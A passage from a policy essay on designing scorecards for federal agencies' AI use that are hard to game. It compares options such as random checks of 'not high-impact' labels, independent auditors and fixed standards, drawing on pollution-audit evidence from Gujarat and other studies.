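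Since 2017, the state of Maharashtra has published ratings of large polluting plants, from one star to five, based on the government's own tests. J-PAL reports that, in pilot results, plants with public ratings were more likely to receive a legally actionable letter from the regulator, but it doesn't report whether they polluted less.

Federal inspectors general don't compete on price for an agency's business, so they have less reason to be lenient than Gujarat's auditors had. A conflict of interest is more likely when an agency hires a contractor to review its AI, or relies on a colleague of the people who built it, as OMB's minimum practices allow.

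### Comparing scorecard designs

A committee that wanted to make an AI scorecard harder to game could choose from several designs:

| Design | Main cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | Access to agency systems and staff who can read the logs | Accurate data can still be a poor guide to harm |
| Random checks of uses labelled not high-impact | Staff time for each check | Uses missing from the inventory escape |
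| Auditors whom the agency does not choose or pay | A central fund | Outsiders have to learn the agency's work |
| Fixed standards instead of a curve | Very little | Results bunch at the cut-off |
| Measures held back or rotated | Grades are harder to compare between years | Agencies may not know what they have to do |
| Credit for disclosing problems | Confirming that the problems are real | Agencies report too many |
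| Published reasons for reclassification | A few hours per use | Agencies copy stock wording |

Random checks of the "not high-impact" label deserve priority because that label removes all the safeguards and nobody routinely tests it. HHS gives the label to almost all of its nearly 450 AI uses, so checking 15% of them would mean about 67 checks. At a week per check, that would take one person about 15 months. The committee could save time by mainly checking uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, plus a few drawn from contracts to catch unlisted uses.

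Independent data are worth paying for where a system already records what it does, but the data must also have consequences for those being monitored. In Surat, Gujarat, factories have monitors that send live emissions readings to the regulator. Researchers randomly assigned half of 344 such factories to a market where they had to trade permits to pollute, and those factories cut their emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the others, according to J-PAL. Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from the market.

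The case for auditors whom the agency neither chooses nor pays is strongest when the agency would otherwise hire a contractor. In Gujarat, proper audits and rechecks together cost about $580 more per plant each year. An AI review would cost far more, since an auditor may need months to understand how an agency decides claims. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning the client's business is expensive, but this would also give auditors and agencies more time to become friendly.

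Fixed standards are better than grading on a curve because every agency can improve at once, but a single cut-off can hide real progress. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits was 57% at plants with their own auditors and 60% under the new rules, a difference that could be due to chance. A pass-or-fail scorecard would have missed most of the improvement. Publishing the percentages behind each pass or fail would avoid this and take almost no extra work.

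Keeping the sample secret is usually fairer than keeping the rules secret. Gujarat's auditors knew which pollutants mattered and that colleges would recheck a fifth of their readings, but they didn't know which readings. Secret measures also make graders' mistakes harder to find, as with undisclosed test data for AI models. Rotating measures is useful where officials shift their gaming to whatever nobody checks, like the Indonesian officials whose relatives got the jobs. A committee could keep the same core measures every year and rotate a few others.

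FITARA's credit for disclosing problems worked badly because it rewarded agencies for reporting more risk, whether or not the risk existed. The Gujarat bonus was better designed because it rewarded auditors for findings that matched the recheck. An AI scorecard could likewise give credit only for problems that a checker confirms in a sample. It could also waive the penalty for an agency that corrects a false label before anyone checks it, which would give the agency a reason to look for its own errors.

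OMB makes agencies publish a summary when they drop a presumed high-impact label. These summaries would be more useful if they named the official who makes the decision, described what that person reviews and gave the date, so that a checker could compare them with the records. Stock wording would satisfy the rule without helping anyone. The Indonesian results suggest that the most useful readers will be people with a personal stake, such as rejected job applicants or veterans who have lost a benefit. The agency would have to tell them that AI was used in their case, and somebody outside the agency should collect their comments.
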